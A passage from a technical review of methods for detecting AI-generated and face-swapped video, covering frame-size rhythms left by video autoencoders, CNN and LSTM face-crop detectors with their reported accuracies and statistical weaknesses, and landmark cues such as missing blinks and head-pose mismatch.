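If the typical level is the median of the other three powers, the original order has a peak ratio of 450 / 7.4, or about 61. (The power at a period of two is a by-product, because a sharp pulse every four frames also contains a faster alternation.) After the swap, the ratio is 10 / 196, or about 0.05, even though the total number of bytes is the same, so the peak ratio depends on when the large frames occur.

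A real clip has many more frames, which makes the typical level steadier. It also has I-frames, which are much larger than the other frames. An I-frame every 16 frames adds power at periods of 16, eight and four frames, so an analyst has to avoid mistaking the effect of I-frames for the pulse.

### Camera clips against generated clips

Gan and colleagues compared 20 generated clips with 20 camera clips of similar content for each of three generators, CogVideoX, Wan2.2 and LTX-Video. They encoded the clips themselves and ranked them by peak ratio, using each generator's group length. This method needs no training and gave AUCs between 0.84 and 0.94. With the H.265 encoder x265, the average AUC over the three generators fell from 0.92 at a QP of 22 to 0.81 at a QP of 37. The H.264 encoder x264 gave nearly the same results.

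Twenty clips per class is a small sample. Gan and colleagues generated new clips for two later sets of tests, and the AUCs for unaltered clips ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 in one set and from 0.80 to 0.99 in the other.

In several tests, Gan and colleagues treated a peak ratio above 3 as the sign of a rhythm. With x264, 25% to 30% of ordinary camera clips also had ratios above 3, so an examiner using that threshold would wrongly flag them.

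The pulse extends beyond any single moving object. Gan and colleagues encoded clips in AV1 and calculated a peak ratio for each block of 64 by 64 pixels. The ratio exceeded 3 in about 60% of the active blocks in CogVideoX and Wan2.2 clips, compared with 31% for LTX-Video and 11% to 13% for camera footage. The pulse was strongest in blocks with a lot of texture.

### Adding the pulse to real footage

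These comparisons alone don't show that the autoencoder causes the pulse, since generated clips differ from camera footage in other ways. Gan and colleagues therefore passed 20 camera clips through each generator's autoencoder, which compressed them to a latent and rebuilt them. They did not use the part of the model that generates new scenes.

| Autoencoder | Median peak ratio, original clips | Median after the round trip | AUC, rebuilt against original |
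|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | 1.4 | 87.0 | 0.99 |
| Wan2.2 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 0.86 |
| LTX-Video | 1.1 | 10.4 | 0.86 |

Gan and colleagues also cut zero, one or two frames from the start of each clip before the round trip. A pulse that belonged to the scene would shift with the cut, whereas one from the autoencoder would stay on the first frame of each new group. The pulse stayed on that first frame in 75% of the CogVideoX clips and 60% to 65% of the Wan2.2 clips, but in only 30% to 50% of the LTX-Video clips. They had decided beforehand to require at least 50%, so they regard the explanation as only partly supported for LTX-Video. The results for the other two models are strong evidence that the autoencoder is enough to produce the pulse.

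### The same rhythm in the pixels

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) also found the grouping, but without using frame sizes. In *VAE Rhythm*, they pass short stretches of a clip through the autoencoder of Wan2.1, starting one frame later each time, and measure how much each rebuilt stretch differs from the original. The difference falls whenever the autoencoder's groups line up with the groups in the clip, so for many generated videos it dips at every fourth starting point.

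Sun and colleagues tested 39 variants of 31 generators. In 30 of the 36 variants for which they had comparable real footage, the rhythm was significantly stronger than in the real clips. Most had a period of four frames. Kling 3.0 had a period of eight, and Wan 2.6 had one of about five, which is what a four-frame rhythm becomes after conversion from 24 to 30 frames per second. Used alone as a detector on clips of up to 480 lines, the rhythm gave an AUC of 0.995 for Wan2.1 and 0.90 for Sora, but only 0.58 for Veo 3.1. Two older generators, Gen-2 and Pika, had a weaker rhythm than real video.

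Sun and colleagues also ran the round-trip test. The rhythm separated real clips from versions rebuilt by Wan2.1's autoencoder with an AUC of 0.90. When they re-encoded real clips with x264, the AUC was about 0.49, so ordinary compression didn't create the rhythm. The agreement between the two teams makes the autoencoder a convincing source of the rhythm, but it doesn't show that frame sizes measure the rhythm reliably.

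### How the pulse disappears

The greatest weakness of the frame-size method is that the encoding used to deliver video can erase the pulse. Gan and colleagues ran their main tests at a constant QP, which lets frame sizes follow how hard the content is to compress. Encoders preparing files for delivery usually vary the QP and often use B-frames, and both affect frame sizes for reasons unrelated to the latent. In their tests, delivery-style encoding erased the pulse in 14 of 15 cases. The AUCs of 0.84 to 0.94 are therefore a poor guide to performance on a clip downloaded from an AI service or a social network.

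The rhythm in the pixels survives re-encoding better. Sun and colleagues re-encoded every clip with x264 at a CRF of 23 before measuring it, and their score changed little when they raised the CRF to 28. Stronger compression, scaling and changes of frame rate can weaken the rhythm. Their method is also much slower, taking about 30 seconds per high-definition clip on a data-centre graphics processor.

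Of the three generators that Gan and colleagues studied, LTX-Video was the hardest to detect reliably. On its nearly motionless clips, the peak ratio gave an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, although each group in this comparison had only three to ten clips per class. Strong random noise reduced the AUC for LTX-Video from 0.80 to 0.62, and simulated film grain reduced it to 0.64. The AUC stayed above 0.9 under the same treatment for the two generators with four-frame groups. LTX-Video's design may be part of the reason. According to HaCohen and colleagues, its decoder network also does the last step of noise removal and adds noise at several layers to create fine detail. This detail could make every frame larger and partly hide the pulse.

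A forger who knows the group length might try to blend the first frame of each group with its neighbours. When Gan and colleagues tried this, the detection AUC rose to between 0.93 and 0.99, because altering every fourth or eighth frame creates a new periodic pattern. Smoothing all the frames made little difference.

Frame sizes can also vary periodically in genuine footage. Yoon, Nam and colleagues (2021) explain in *Frame-rate Up-conversion Detection Based on Convolutional Neural Network for Learning Spatiotemporal Features* that raising a video's frame rate leaves periodic traces, and that the simplest method is to repeat frames. Going from 24 to 30 frames per second this way makes one frame in every five a repeat, which takes up almost no space. A program looking for video from an unknown generator would have to search for any short period, so it could mistake such a video for a generated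 one.

### Telling four commercial generators apart

Gan and colleagues also trained classifiers on frame sizes, an approach they call CoDe, to identify which of four commercial generators (Grok, HeyGen, MiniMax or Wan) had made a clip. This dataset has no camera footage, so the accuracies measure how well the classifiers tell the four generators apart, not whether they can recognise real video.

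All the clips are 832 by 480 pixels and the same length, with about 26 clips per generator. Gan and colleagues re-encoded them with each of three codecs. They never put clips made from the same prompt in both the training and test sets. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Classifier | H.264 | H.265 | AV1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on frame sizes | 89.2% | 84.1% | 83.0% |
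| Decision trees on frame sizes | 87.9% | 83.1% | 60.0% |
| Transformer on frame sizes | 80.6% | 78.4% | 60.6% |
| UnivFD, on pixels | 72.7% | 73.6% | 73.4% |
| Logistic regression on width and height | 25.0% | 25.2% | 25.4% |

The best classifier was also the simplest, logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Its inputs were the frame sizes divided by the clip's average, so it could not rely on one company's clips being larger overall. UnivFD is an existing detector that uses features from a general-purpose image network.

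Most of this accuracy comes from the broader pattern of sizes across the predicted frames, not from the four- or eight-frame pulse. That pattern reflects how much of each new frame the encoder fails to predict. When Gan and colleagues gave a classifier only four measurements of rhythm (the peak ratios at periods of two, four and eight frames, and the position of the pulse), it was right 53% to 55% of the time. I-frame sizes were not essential either, since accuracy fell by less than two percentage points when the team replaced them with values interpolated from neighbouring frames and retrained the decision trees and the Transformer.

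Only Grok had a strong four-frame pulse, with a median peak ratio of about 16. Wan's ratio was 2.5 in H.264 and 1.7 in H.265, even though the openly released Wan models use groups of four frames. Gan and colleagues suggest that the company's own encoding had erased the pulse before they received the clips. Sun and colleagues' findings suggest another possible explanation. If these clips had also been converted from 24 to 30 frames per second, the pulse would have moved to a period of about five frames, and a test for a four-frame period would miss it.

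Grok's pulse also has more than one possible explanation. It fits a model that handles frames in groups of four, and Sun and colleagues found a four-frame rhythm in Grok's pixels. However, they note that some generated videos are already encoded in a repeating pattern of three B-frames and a P-frame, which could also produce a four-frame pulse. They showed that Grok's encoder settings do not create a rhythm in their pixel measurement, but that test doesn't cover frame sizes after a second encoding.

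The same problem affects the whole commercial test. Each company had already compressed its clips, and an earlier encoding can change the frame sizes in a later one, for example when an old I-frame is re-encoded as a P-frame. The classifiers may therefore have partly learned to recognise each company's export settings. If so, a company could change its "fingerprint" by updating its encoder, without changing its generator.

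### A probe that used only width and height

Gan and colleagues tested CoDe against camera footage on DeepAction, a dataset that Bohacek and Farid (2024) introduced in *Human Action CLIPs*. It contains 3,100 clips of human actions from seven generators, plus 100 stock videos of the same actions. The clips differ in length and frame size, so a detector may be able to identify their source without examining any evidence of generation.

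To measure this effect, Gan and colleagues trained a logistic regression on only the frame width and height. The first two columns below use the original files, and the last two use the first 16 frames of each clip, cropped to 512 by 448 pixels. Each figure is a balanced accuracy, the average of the share of real clips and the share of generated clips classified correctly. "New" means a generator left out of the training data.

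| Detector | Original, known | Original, new | Cropped, known | Cropped, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width and height only | 96.0% | 89.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| CoDe, decision trees | 94.9% | 87.0% | 69.9% | 67.3% |
| CoDe, Transformer | 94.5% | 75.6% | 74.1% | 70.0% |
| UnivFD, on pixels | 93.9% | 86.4% | 90.5% | 85.9% |

On the original files, a probe using only two numbers, neither containing information about the picture, outperformed every detector. An accuracy of 95% on those files therefore doesn't show that a detector can recognise generated video. Once all the clips had the same dimensions and length, the probe did no better than chance, and CoDe lost 20 to 25 points on known generators. UnivFD lost only about three, which suggests that it had mostly been using the content of the frames.

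The short crops put CoDe at a disadvantage, since 16 frames contain only about four groups of four. On 192-frame crops, its decision trees separated camera footage from generated video with 88.8% accuracy, but its Transformer reached only 51.1%. Longer clips can therefore help, though the result depends heavily on the classifier.

CoDe's clearest advantage on DeepAction was speed. Reading the frame sizes took about a third of a second per clip, while decoding the video for UnivFD took 3.9 seconds. But CoDe had to re-encode H.264 files first, which took about 45 seconds and made it slower than UnivFD.

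## Convolutional and recurrent networks on face crops

A face swap changes only a small part of each frame, so deepfake detectors usually analyze just the face. A typical detector crops the face from consecutive frames and scores the crops with a CNN followed by a recurrent network. Simpler detectors average a CNN's scores for individual frames. Both designs have exceeded 95% accuracy on videos similar to their training data, so it is unclear what the recurrent network adds.

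### From a video to a row of faces

The choice of frames limits the evidence available to a detector. Flicker appears between neighbouring frames, so recurrent detectors normally take consecutive ones. Some use five, which cover a sixth of a second at 30 frames per second, and others use 40, which cover 1.3 seconds. Taking every fifth frame covers more of the video for the same computation but misses the changes from one frame to the next.

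A detector that uses only a short run of frames from the start of a video can also miss a face swapped in a later shot. *An Investigation into the Utilisation of CNN with LSTM for Video Deepfake Detection* (2024), a review of 45 studies, lists several detectors that use only the first 100 or 150 frames.

A face detector then draws a box around the face in each frame. In *The Effectiveness of Temporal Dependency in Deepfake Video Detection*, Rowan and Pears (2022) made the crop 1.3 times the size of the face, which leaves some genuine hair, neck and background for the CNN to compare with the face.

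Many detectors also align the crops. In *Recurrent Convolutional Strategies*, Sabir and colleagues locate seven landmarks: the corners of both eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. They then shift, rotate and scale the picture to bring these points close to fixed positions in a square of 224 by 224 pixels. A point (*x*, *y*) moves to

*x*′ = *s*(*x* cos θ − *y* sin θ) + *a*

*y*′ = *s*(*x* sin θ + *y* cos θ) + *b*

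where *s* is the change of scale, θ the angle of rotation, and *a* and *b* the shift. These four numbers can undo a tilt of the head or a step towards the camera, but not a turn to the side or an opening mouth. Most of the remaining change between crops comes from expression, lighting and any faults in the swap. Some also comes from the alignment itself, because small landmark errors make even a genuine face tremble slightly.

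### MesoNet and single frames

Afchar, Nozick and colleagues (2018), in *MesoNet*, built one of the first detectors aimed at Deepfakes. They argued that compression destroys most of the fine noise used in image forensics, and that even people struggle to recognise a fake face by its overall appearance. They therefore chose small networks that respond to patterns of intermediate size. The networks scored each frame separately.

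Meso-4, the simpler of the two MesoNet networks, takes a face crop of 256 by 256 pixels. After each convolutional layer, a pooling step shrinks the layer's output by keeping only the largest value in each small square.

| Layer of Meso-4 | Grid after pooling | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 filters of 3 × 3 | 128 × 128 × 8 | 224 |
| 8 filters of 5 × 5 | 64 × 64 × 8 | 1,608 |
| 16 filters of 5 × 5 | 32 × 32 × 16 | 3,216 |
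| 16 filters of 5 × 5 | 8 × 8 × 16 | 6,416 |
| Hidden layer of 16 units | 16 | 16,400 |
| Output | 1 | 17 |
| Normalisation between layers | | 96 |
| Total | | 27,977 |

Each of the eight filters in the first layer covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours and adds one constant, called a bias, to the result. Each filter therefore has 28 weights, and the layer has 224. The other network, MesoInception-4, has 28,615 weights and replaces the first two layers with groups of parallel filters that cover areas of different sizes.

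To train and test their networks, Afchar and colleagues collected 175 Deepfake clips from online platforms and took real faces from other internet sources. They tried to give both classes the same mix of high and low resolution and removed badly cropped faces by hand. They also trained separate versions on Face2Face videos from the original FaceForensics collection.

| Network | Deepfakes, single frames | Deepfakes, averaged over each video | Face2Face at c23, single frames | Face2Face at c23, averaged |
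|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meso-4 | 89.1% | 96.9% | 92.4% | 95.3% |
| MesoInception-4 | 91.7% | 98.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

The often-quoted detection rates of 98% and 95% come from averaging predictions over the frames of each video. On Deepfakes, averaging cut MesoInception-4's error rate from 8.3% to 1.6% without using the order of the frames. Afchar and colleagues point out that such a gain isn't guaranteed in theory, since the frames of one video are so alike. They suggest that most frames in a typical video are clear enough to outweigh the few in which movement blurs the face or something covers it.

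Averaging MesoInception-4's predictions over I-frames alone, in the hope that these would contain less compression damage, lowered its accuracy on Deepfakes to 95.9%. A clip of a few seconds may have only three I-frames, too few for averaging to help much.

To find out which cues Meso-4 used, the team generated pictures that strongly activated individual units in its hidden layer. Units that pushed the score towards "real" responded to detailed eyes, noses and mouths, while those that pushed it towards "fake" responded to a detailed background around a smooth face. This fits how an autoencoder works, since it compresses the face into a short code and loses detail that the rest of the frame keeps. The blur is present in every frame, so a detector can use it without information about movement.

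### Xception

François Chollet introduced Xception in 2017 to classify ordinary photographs. It has 36 convolutional layers and about 21 million weights before its final layer. Its name is short for "extreme Inception", after an earlier family of networks that combined filters of several sizes.

In an ordinary convolutional layer, each filter covers a small patch of the grid and all of its channels, which are the separate values stored at each position. Xception splits this work into two steps. It first applies one 3 by 3 filter to each channel separately to detect spatial patterns, then uses 1 by 1 filters to combine the channels at each position.

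The middle part of Xception has 728 channels. An ordinary layer there would need 3 × 3 × 728 × 728 = 4,769,856 weights. The two-step version needs 3 × 3 × 728 for the first step and 728 × 728 for the second, a total of 536,536, or about a ninth as many. This reduction keeps the network to a manageable size despite its many layers. For most groups of layers, a shortcut connection adds the group's input to its output, which makes such a deep network easier to train. At the end, Xception averages each of 2,048 channels over the whole grid to produce its list of features.

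Rössler and colleagues took an Xception network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and retrained it to separate real faces from fakes. This method, called transfer learning, helps when fakes are scarce, because the network's early filters already respond to edges and textures.

A bigger network is not always more accurate. When Afchar and colleagues trained Xception on Face2Face videos at c23, it classified 93.5% of single frames correctly, while MesoInception-4, which has about 700 times fewer weights, classified 93.4%. They could not reproduce the better results that Rössler and colleagues had published for Xception, so its accuracy evidently depends on how it is trained, and compression also affects it considerably.

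### How an LSTM processes 40 frames

An LSTM keeps two lists of numbers as it works through a sequence: a memory *c* and an output *h*. At frame *t* it receives the feature list *x*ₜ and calculates

- input gate: *i*ₜ = σ(W₁*x*ₜ + U₁*h*ₜ₋₁ + b₁)
- forget gate: *f*ₜ = σ(W₂*x*ₜ + U₂*h*ₜ₋₁ + b₂)
- output gate: *o*ₜ = σ(W₃*x*ₜ + U₃*h*ₜ₋₁ + b₃)
- candidate: *g*ₜ = tanh(W₄*x*ₜ + U₄*h*ₜ₋₁ + b₄)
- new memory: *c*ₜ = *f*ₜ ⊙ *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ ⊙ *g*ₜ
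- new output: *h*ₜ = *o*ₜ ⊙ tanh(*c*ₜ)

Each W and U is a table of weights, and each b is a list of biases. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry.

The forget gate sets how much of the old memory to keep, and the input gate sets how much of the candidate to add. Suppose one entry of the memory is 0.8, its forget gate is 0.9, its input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is −0.4. The new memory is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.52. With an output gate of 0.5, the new output is 0.5 × tanh(0.52), or about 0.24.

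The table shows how a detector processes 40 frames using InceptionV3, a CNN from the family that preceded Xception, and an LSTM with 2,048 units.

| Stage | Shape | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Frames of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours | 40 × 299 × 299 × 3 | 10,728,120 |
| Last grid in the CNN | 40 × 8 × 8 × 2,048 | 5,242,880 |
| Features averaged over the grid | 40 × 2,048 | 81,920 |
| LSTM output after frame 40 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
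| Fully connected layer | 512 | 512 |
| Probabilities of "real" and "fake" | 2 | 2 |

The LSTM receives less than a hundredth as many values as the original frames contain. Averaging over the grid also discards the position of each feature, so these values may hardly change if a seam moves from the left cheek to the right.

The LSTM itself is large. Each of its four sets of weights needs 2,048 × 2,048 weights for the features, the same number for the previous output, and 2,048 biases. The total is

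4 × (2,048 × 2,048 + 2,048 × 2,048 + 2,048) = 33,562,624

Some software stores two biases for each unit in each set, which adds another 8,192 parameters. A GRU has three sets of weights instead of an LSTM's four, so it is about a quarter smaller.

A dataset of 600 videos might provide 420 for training, or one video for every 80,000 weights in the LSTM. Each clip has 81,920 input values and only one label. With so many more inputs than clips, even a weighted sum of the inputs could usually separate the training clips perfectly with random labels. High accuracy on the training videos is therefore almost no evidence that the network can detect fakes in new ones.

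Designers can reduce this risk by using dropout, which sets a random share of the values to zero during training, and by stopping training once performance on the validation videos no longer improves. A large network may still work well on new videos, but designers can only find out by testing it on them. If those videos come from the same sources as the training data, the test can't show whether the network has learned to recognise the sources.

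### Güera and Delp's 600 videos

Güera and Delp (2018) built such a detector in *Deepfake Video Detection Using Recurrent Neural Networks*. They used an InceptionV3 pretrained on ImageNet, without retraining it on fakes, and an LSTM of the size calculated above. They mainly looked for flicker, especially changes in the lighting on the face between frames. Unlike most later teams, they resized whole frames instead of cropping the face.

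Güera and Delp collected 300 Deepfakes from video-hosting websites. According to *A Survey of Deep Fake Detection for Trial Courts* (2022), they randomly selected 300 real videos from HOHA, a research collection of human actions in Hollywood films. They chose HOHA because many Deepfakes use film footage, and they wanted the network to learn signs of manipulation instead of the subjects of the videos.

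That choice leaves other differences between the classes. The fakes had passed through face-swapping software and the encoders of several websites, while the real clips came from one archive with its own compression history. Resizing every frame to 299 by 299 pixels hides the original dimensions but not differences in sharpness or compression. The network could score well by recognising which collection a clip came from, a problem called corpus identity.

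According to *Detecting Deepfake Videos* (2020), Güera and Delp used 70% of the videos for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Test accuracy was 96.7% with sequences of 20 frames and 97.1% with 40 or 80. Their introduction also calls the detector 94% more accurate than random guessing, which is the same result, since 97% is 1.94 times 50%.

The test set had only 90 videos. With one verdict per video, an accuracy of 97% would mean about three errors, and the true accuracy could plausibly be between 91% and 99%. The survey for trial courts attributes the high accuracy to the small dataset.

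Accuracy barely changed between 20 and 80 frames, so there is little evidence that the detector needed information from a longer stretch of video. It could have relied on brief flicker, or on blur or compression visible in every frame. Güera and Delp published no result for the CNN without the LSTM, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Five aligned faces

Sabir and colleagues compared detectors that use a sequence of frames with detectors that use single frames. They used heavily compressed (c40) FaceForensics++ videos, in which the real and fake clips came from the same footage and had the same final compression. This avoids the most obvious differences between the collections that Güera and Delp used.

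Their best detector takes five aligned crops. Its CNN is a DenseNet, in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers, so fine detail such as a broken jawline can reach the final features. The recurrent part is a pair of GRUs, one reading the frames forwards and the other backwards. The team first trained the CNN alone to recognise fakes, then trained the whole detector, which lets the CNN adapt its features to the sequence.

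| Aligned DenseNet | One frame | Five frames, forwards only | Five frames, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | 96.4% | 96.7% | 96.9% |
| Face2Face | 87.2% | 93.2% | 94.4% |
| FaceSwap | 96.1% | 95.8% | 96.3% |

Using a sequence of frames made almost no difference for the two kinds of face swap, but it produced a large gain on Face2Face, which changes the expression. Part of that gain only recovered what the single-frame DenseNet had lost when the team added alignment, since it had scored 90.7% before then.

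Sabir and colleagues compared one frame with five, processed forwards, for two CNNs, with and without alignment, on three kinds of fake. Five frames did better in six of the 12 comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one, which does not quite support their conclusion that a sequence consistently beats a single frame. With alignment, five frames did better in four of six comparisons, including both on Face2Face. The benefit therefore depends on the kind of fake and on how the crops are prepared.

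Connecting separate recurrent networks to four levels of the DenseNet lowered accuracy from 96.9% to 94.4% on DeepFakes and from 94.4% to 89.9% on Face2Face. The team suspected that the additional weights had made the network overfit, meaning that it learned details specific to the training videos, since the dataset has only 1,000 real clips.

### Keeping the layout of the face

In *A Convolutional LSTM based Residual Network for Deepfake Video Detection*, Tariq, Lee and Woo (2020) compared consecutive frames of Deepfakes and found small, local changes, such as a patch of the face suddenly becoming brighter or the eyes, lips or eyebrows changing size. An LSTM given only a list of averaged features may miss such changes. Their detector, CLRNet, therefore uses convolutional LSTMs, which other researchers had developed in 2015 to forecast rainfall from sequences of weather maps.

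A convolutional LSTM replaces the lists *x*, *h* and *c* with grids of rows, columns and channels, written here in capitals. It also replaces the multiplications by W and U with small sliding filters. The input gate becomes

*I*ₜ = σ(W₁ ∗ *X*ₜ + U₁ ∗ *H*ₜ₋₁ + V₁ ⊙ *C*ₜ₋₁ + b₁)

where ∗ means sliding a filter across the grid. The additional term with V₁ lets the old memory influence the gate directly. Each position in the memory depends on the same small area of the new frame and of the previous output, so the network can register a change at the left eye separately from one at the mouth.

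Sliding filters also reduce the number of weights. With 3 by 3 filters and 64 channels throughout, the W, U and b parts need 4 × (2 × 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 + 64) = 295,168 weights, whatever the size of the picture. An ordinary LSTM would need more than 400 billion weights to take a 60 by 60 grid with 64 channels as one long list and produce an output of the same size.

CLRNet stacks many of these layers, with shortcut connections like those in Xception. Its input is five consecutive face crops of 240 by 240 pixels. Tariq and colleagues took 16 such sequences from each FaceForensics++ video. They trained on 750 real and 750 fake videos, validated on 125 of each, and tested on another 125 of each. They trained a separate CLRNet for each kind of fake.

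CLRNet's reported F1 scores are 99.0% on DeepFakes, 98.1% on FaceSwap and 99.5% on NeuralTextures. F1 combines the share of flagged clips that are fake with the share of fakes that the detector flags. The table compares the first two scores with those of the other detectors in the same paper.

| Detector | Frames | DeepFakes | FaceSwap | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLRNet | 5 | 99.0% | 98.1% | F1, new test |
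| ForensicTransfer | 1 | 99.4% | 96.2% | F1, new test |
| Xception, trained by Tariq and colleagues | 1 | 86.0% | 85.4% | F1, new test |
| Sabir and colleagues | 5 | 96.9% | 96.3% | Accuracy on c40 videos |
| Xception, trained by Rössler and colleagues | 1 | 96.4% | 90.3% | Share of fakes recognised in 1,000 benchmark images |

Only the first three rows of the table above come from the same test. The last row comes from the benchmark on which Xception also labelled 47.6% of real images fake. Tariq and colleagues list 94.35% as Sabir's result for FaceSwap, but that is the figure for Face2Face. The table uses the correct FaceSwap figure, which halves CLRNet's apparent lead.

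ForensicTransfer, an autoencoder by Cozzolino and others, is the most informative of the three comparable detectors. It scores single frames, yet it slightly outperformed CLRNet on DeepFakes and came within two points of it on FaceSwap. CLRNet is accurate on these videos, but the comparison doesn't show that its accuracy comes from movement. Tariq and colleagues would have had to test the same network without its recurrent connections to show that.

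### How an LSTM can ignore time

The equations show how a CNN-LSTM can do well without using any change between frames. Suppose training makes all the U weights zero and pushes the forget and input gates close to 1. The memory after *T* frames is then approximately

*c* = *g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₜ, up to *t* = *T*

and each term depends on only one frame. If the CNN has a feature for blurred skin, the memory simply adds up the blur. Its total would be the same in any order, so the LSTM would be doing much the same job as averaging.

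An LSTM can also do things that averaging can't. In the table, each number stands for the brightness of a cheek in one frame.

| Clip | Brightness in four frames | Average | Total change between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady face | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flickering face | 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| One change of lighting | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

All three clips have the same average brightness, but an LSTM can tell them apart if one part of its memory stores the last value and another adds up the changes. However, training adjusts the weights only to produce correct labels. If blur is enough to label nearly all the training clips correctly, training puts little pressure on the LSTM to learn the more complicated calculation.

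The simplest way to test whether the LSTM helps is to average the same CNN's scores over the same frames. If the average is as accurate as the LSTM's score, the recurrent part did not improve accuracy on those videos. Researchers can also repeat one frame 40 times, which removes all movement, or shuffle the frames. If accuracy stays the same after shuffling, the detector does not depend on frame order. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because shuffling makes genuine faces jump as well.

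Sabir's comparison of one frame with five does not settle the question, because five frames also give a detector more chances to find a clear view of the face. Simply averaging over frames raised MesoInception-4's accuracy by about two points on Face2Face and almost seven on Deepfakes. Those gains were measured on different videos and with many more than five frames, so they can't be subtracted from Sabir's results, but they are large enough to matter.

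### Tests of the recurrent layer

Rowan and Pears tested two CNNs with and without an LSTM to measure what the LSTM adds. They used 40 consecutive face crops from each video in a c23 subset of FaceForensics++, which contained real clips and three kinds of fake. One CNN was Meso-4, which they retrained on these videos. The other was a ResNet50, a larger CNN that an earlier team had trained to recognise the marks left by warping a synthetic face into place. Rowan and Pears kept its feature weights fixed so that it would still respond to warping.

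They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which differs from AUC but is also 1 for a perfect detector. The curve plots precision (the share of flagged videos that are fake) against recall (the share of fakes that are flagged).

| CNN | Without LSTM | With LSTM | Weights in the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meso-4 | 0.940 | 0.990 | 8,392,704 |
| ResNet50 for warping marks | 0.856 | 0.782 | 33,562,624 |

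Adding an LSTM improved Meso-4 but made the warping detector worse. Rowan and Pears suggest that the way warping varies over time is no more useful than the warping in a single frame. The size of the warping detector's LSTM may also have contributed, since it has four times as many weights as Meso-4's LSTM and was trained on the same data.

They then used McNemar's test to check whether the differences could be due to chance. The test considers only the videos that one detector classifies correctly and the other does not. They ran it separately for real videos and each kind of fake. Only one of the eight results was significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, with Meso-4 doing better with the LSTM on real videos (*p* = 0.015). In eight independent tests with no true differences, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 is about a third. A standard correction for eight tests would lower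 the threshold to about 0.006, and this result would not be significant.

Adding an LSTM improved Meso-4, but the improvement may come from the number of frames rather than their order. Meso-4 scored a single frame without the LSTM and used 40 with it. Rowan and Pears did not test whether averaging Meso-4's scores over those 40 frames would give the same improvement.

The 2024 review concludes that CNN-LSTMs generally outperform CNNs alone, though the result depends on the dataset. Some of its comparisons are weak evidence for this. One compares an AUC of 0.99 for a CNN-LSTM with an accuracy of 70.1% for Xception from another study, which are different measures on different videos. In another, a CNN-LSTM by Suratkar and Kazi scored 97.26 against 97.18 for the winner of a detection competition, but the margin is negligible and the two systems were designed separately.

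The best evidence on whether an LSTM helps comes from detectors tested with and without one. In *Two-branch Recurrent Network for Isolating Deepfakes in Videos*, Masi, Killekar and colleagues (2020) pass aligned faces to a bidirectional LSTM and train the whole network together. According to the review, the AUC on c40 videos was 0.815 with the LSTM and 0.760 without it. Fuad and colleagues found no benefit from an LSTM with frames of 256 by 256 pixels, but a 9% improvement at 512 by 512. Taviti and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving once the input reached 60 frames per second.

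Other detectors give the recurrent network more specific input, such as the state of the eyes or landmark positions. *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM model for Video Deepfake Detection by Leveraging Optical Flow* (2022) uses the estimated movement of pixels. With these inputs, blur and skin texture affect the result less.

A 3D CNN can also track changes over time without a recurrent network. It slides its filters across neighbouring frames as well as across the picture, so even its first layer can respond to flicker. *Deepfake Video Detection with Convolutional and Recurrent Networks*, a student project, cites a comparison by Lima and colleagues in which a 3D CNN was over 20% more accurate than a CNN-LSTM. The 3D networks were pretrained on a large collection of action videos but the recurrent one was not, so the gap may partly reflect pretraining.

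Recent systems still combine CNNs with LSTMs. *A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Multimodal DeepFake Detection* (2025) describes a detector that pairs an LSTM with EfficientNet-B0, a compact CNN. It reached 97.9% accuracy and outperformed XceptionNet, but the two detectors use different CNNs, so this result doesn't isolate the LSTM's contribution either. Petmezas and others (2025) follow the CNN and LSTM with a Transformer, which compares all the steps of a sequence with one another. Their system analyses measurements from a 3D model of the face and compares a suspect video with genuine footage of the same person. It can therefore look for a mismatch in how that person's face moves, but only when genuine footage is available.

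## Facial landmarks that move wrongly from frame to frame

A detector can use only the positions of a face's landmarks and ignore colour and texture. The usual software marks 68 points along the jaw, eyebrows, nose, eyes and lips, which reduces each frame to 136 coordinates. These coordinates omit signs such as blurred skin and blended seams, but they keep the shape and movement of the face, which researchers hoped would survive compression better than fine texture. The earliest detectors of this kind each looked for a single fault.

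### Missing blinks

*In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) reported that people in early Deepfakes seldom blinked. An adult at rest blinks about 17 times a minute, for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds each time. People rarely publish photographs of themselves with their eyes closed, so a face-swapping network trained on such photographs has few examples of closed eyes to learn from.

The program by Li and colleagues uses landmarks to align the face and crop each eye. A CNN extracts features from each crop, and an LSTM uses the sequence of features to classify the eye as open or closed in each frame. On ten test videos the AUC was 0.99, compared with 0.98 for a CNN alone and 0.79 for a simple ratio of the eye's height to its width. These figures measure how well each method recognises closed eyes, not how well it detects fakes. Li and colleagues also made 49 fake videos, but they did not report how accurately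 the program distinguished them from real ones.

Even if every blink could be detected, the absence of blinks in a short clip would be weak evidence that it is fake. If blinks came at random moments, about 6% of genuine ten-second clips would contain none at the resting rate. Reading lowers the rate to about 4.5 blinks a minute. At that rate, nearly half of genuine ten-second clips would contain none, so a real video of a politician reading from a script could look fake.

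Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019) note in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* that shortly after this detection method became public, the next generation of software could produce blinks. Forgers simply added pictures of the person blinking to the training data.

### Two estimates of one head pose

A face swap replaces the middle of the face but leaves the jawline unchanged. In *Exposing Deep Fakes Using Inconsistent Head Poses*, Yang, Li and Lyu (2018) reasoned that the two parts would not quite line up. They compared 795 pairs of pictures and found that the generating network moved central landmarks by an average of 1.5 pixels in a 64-by-64-pixel crop.

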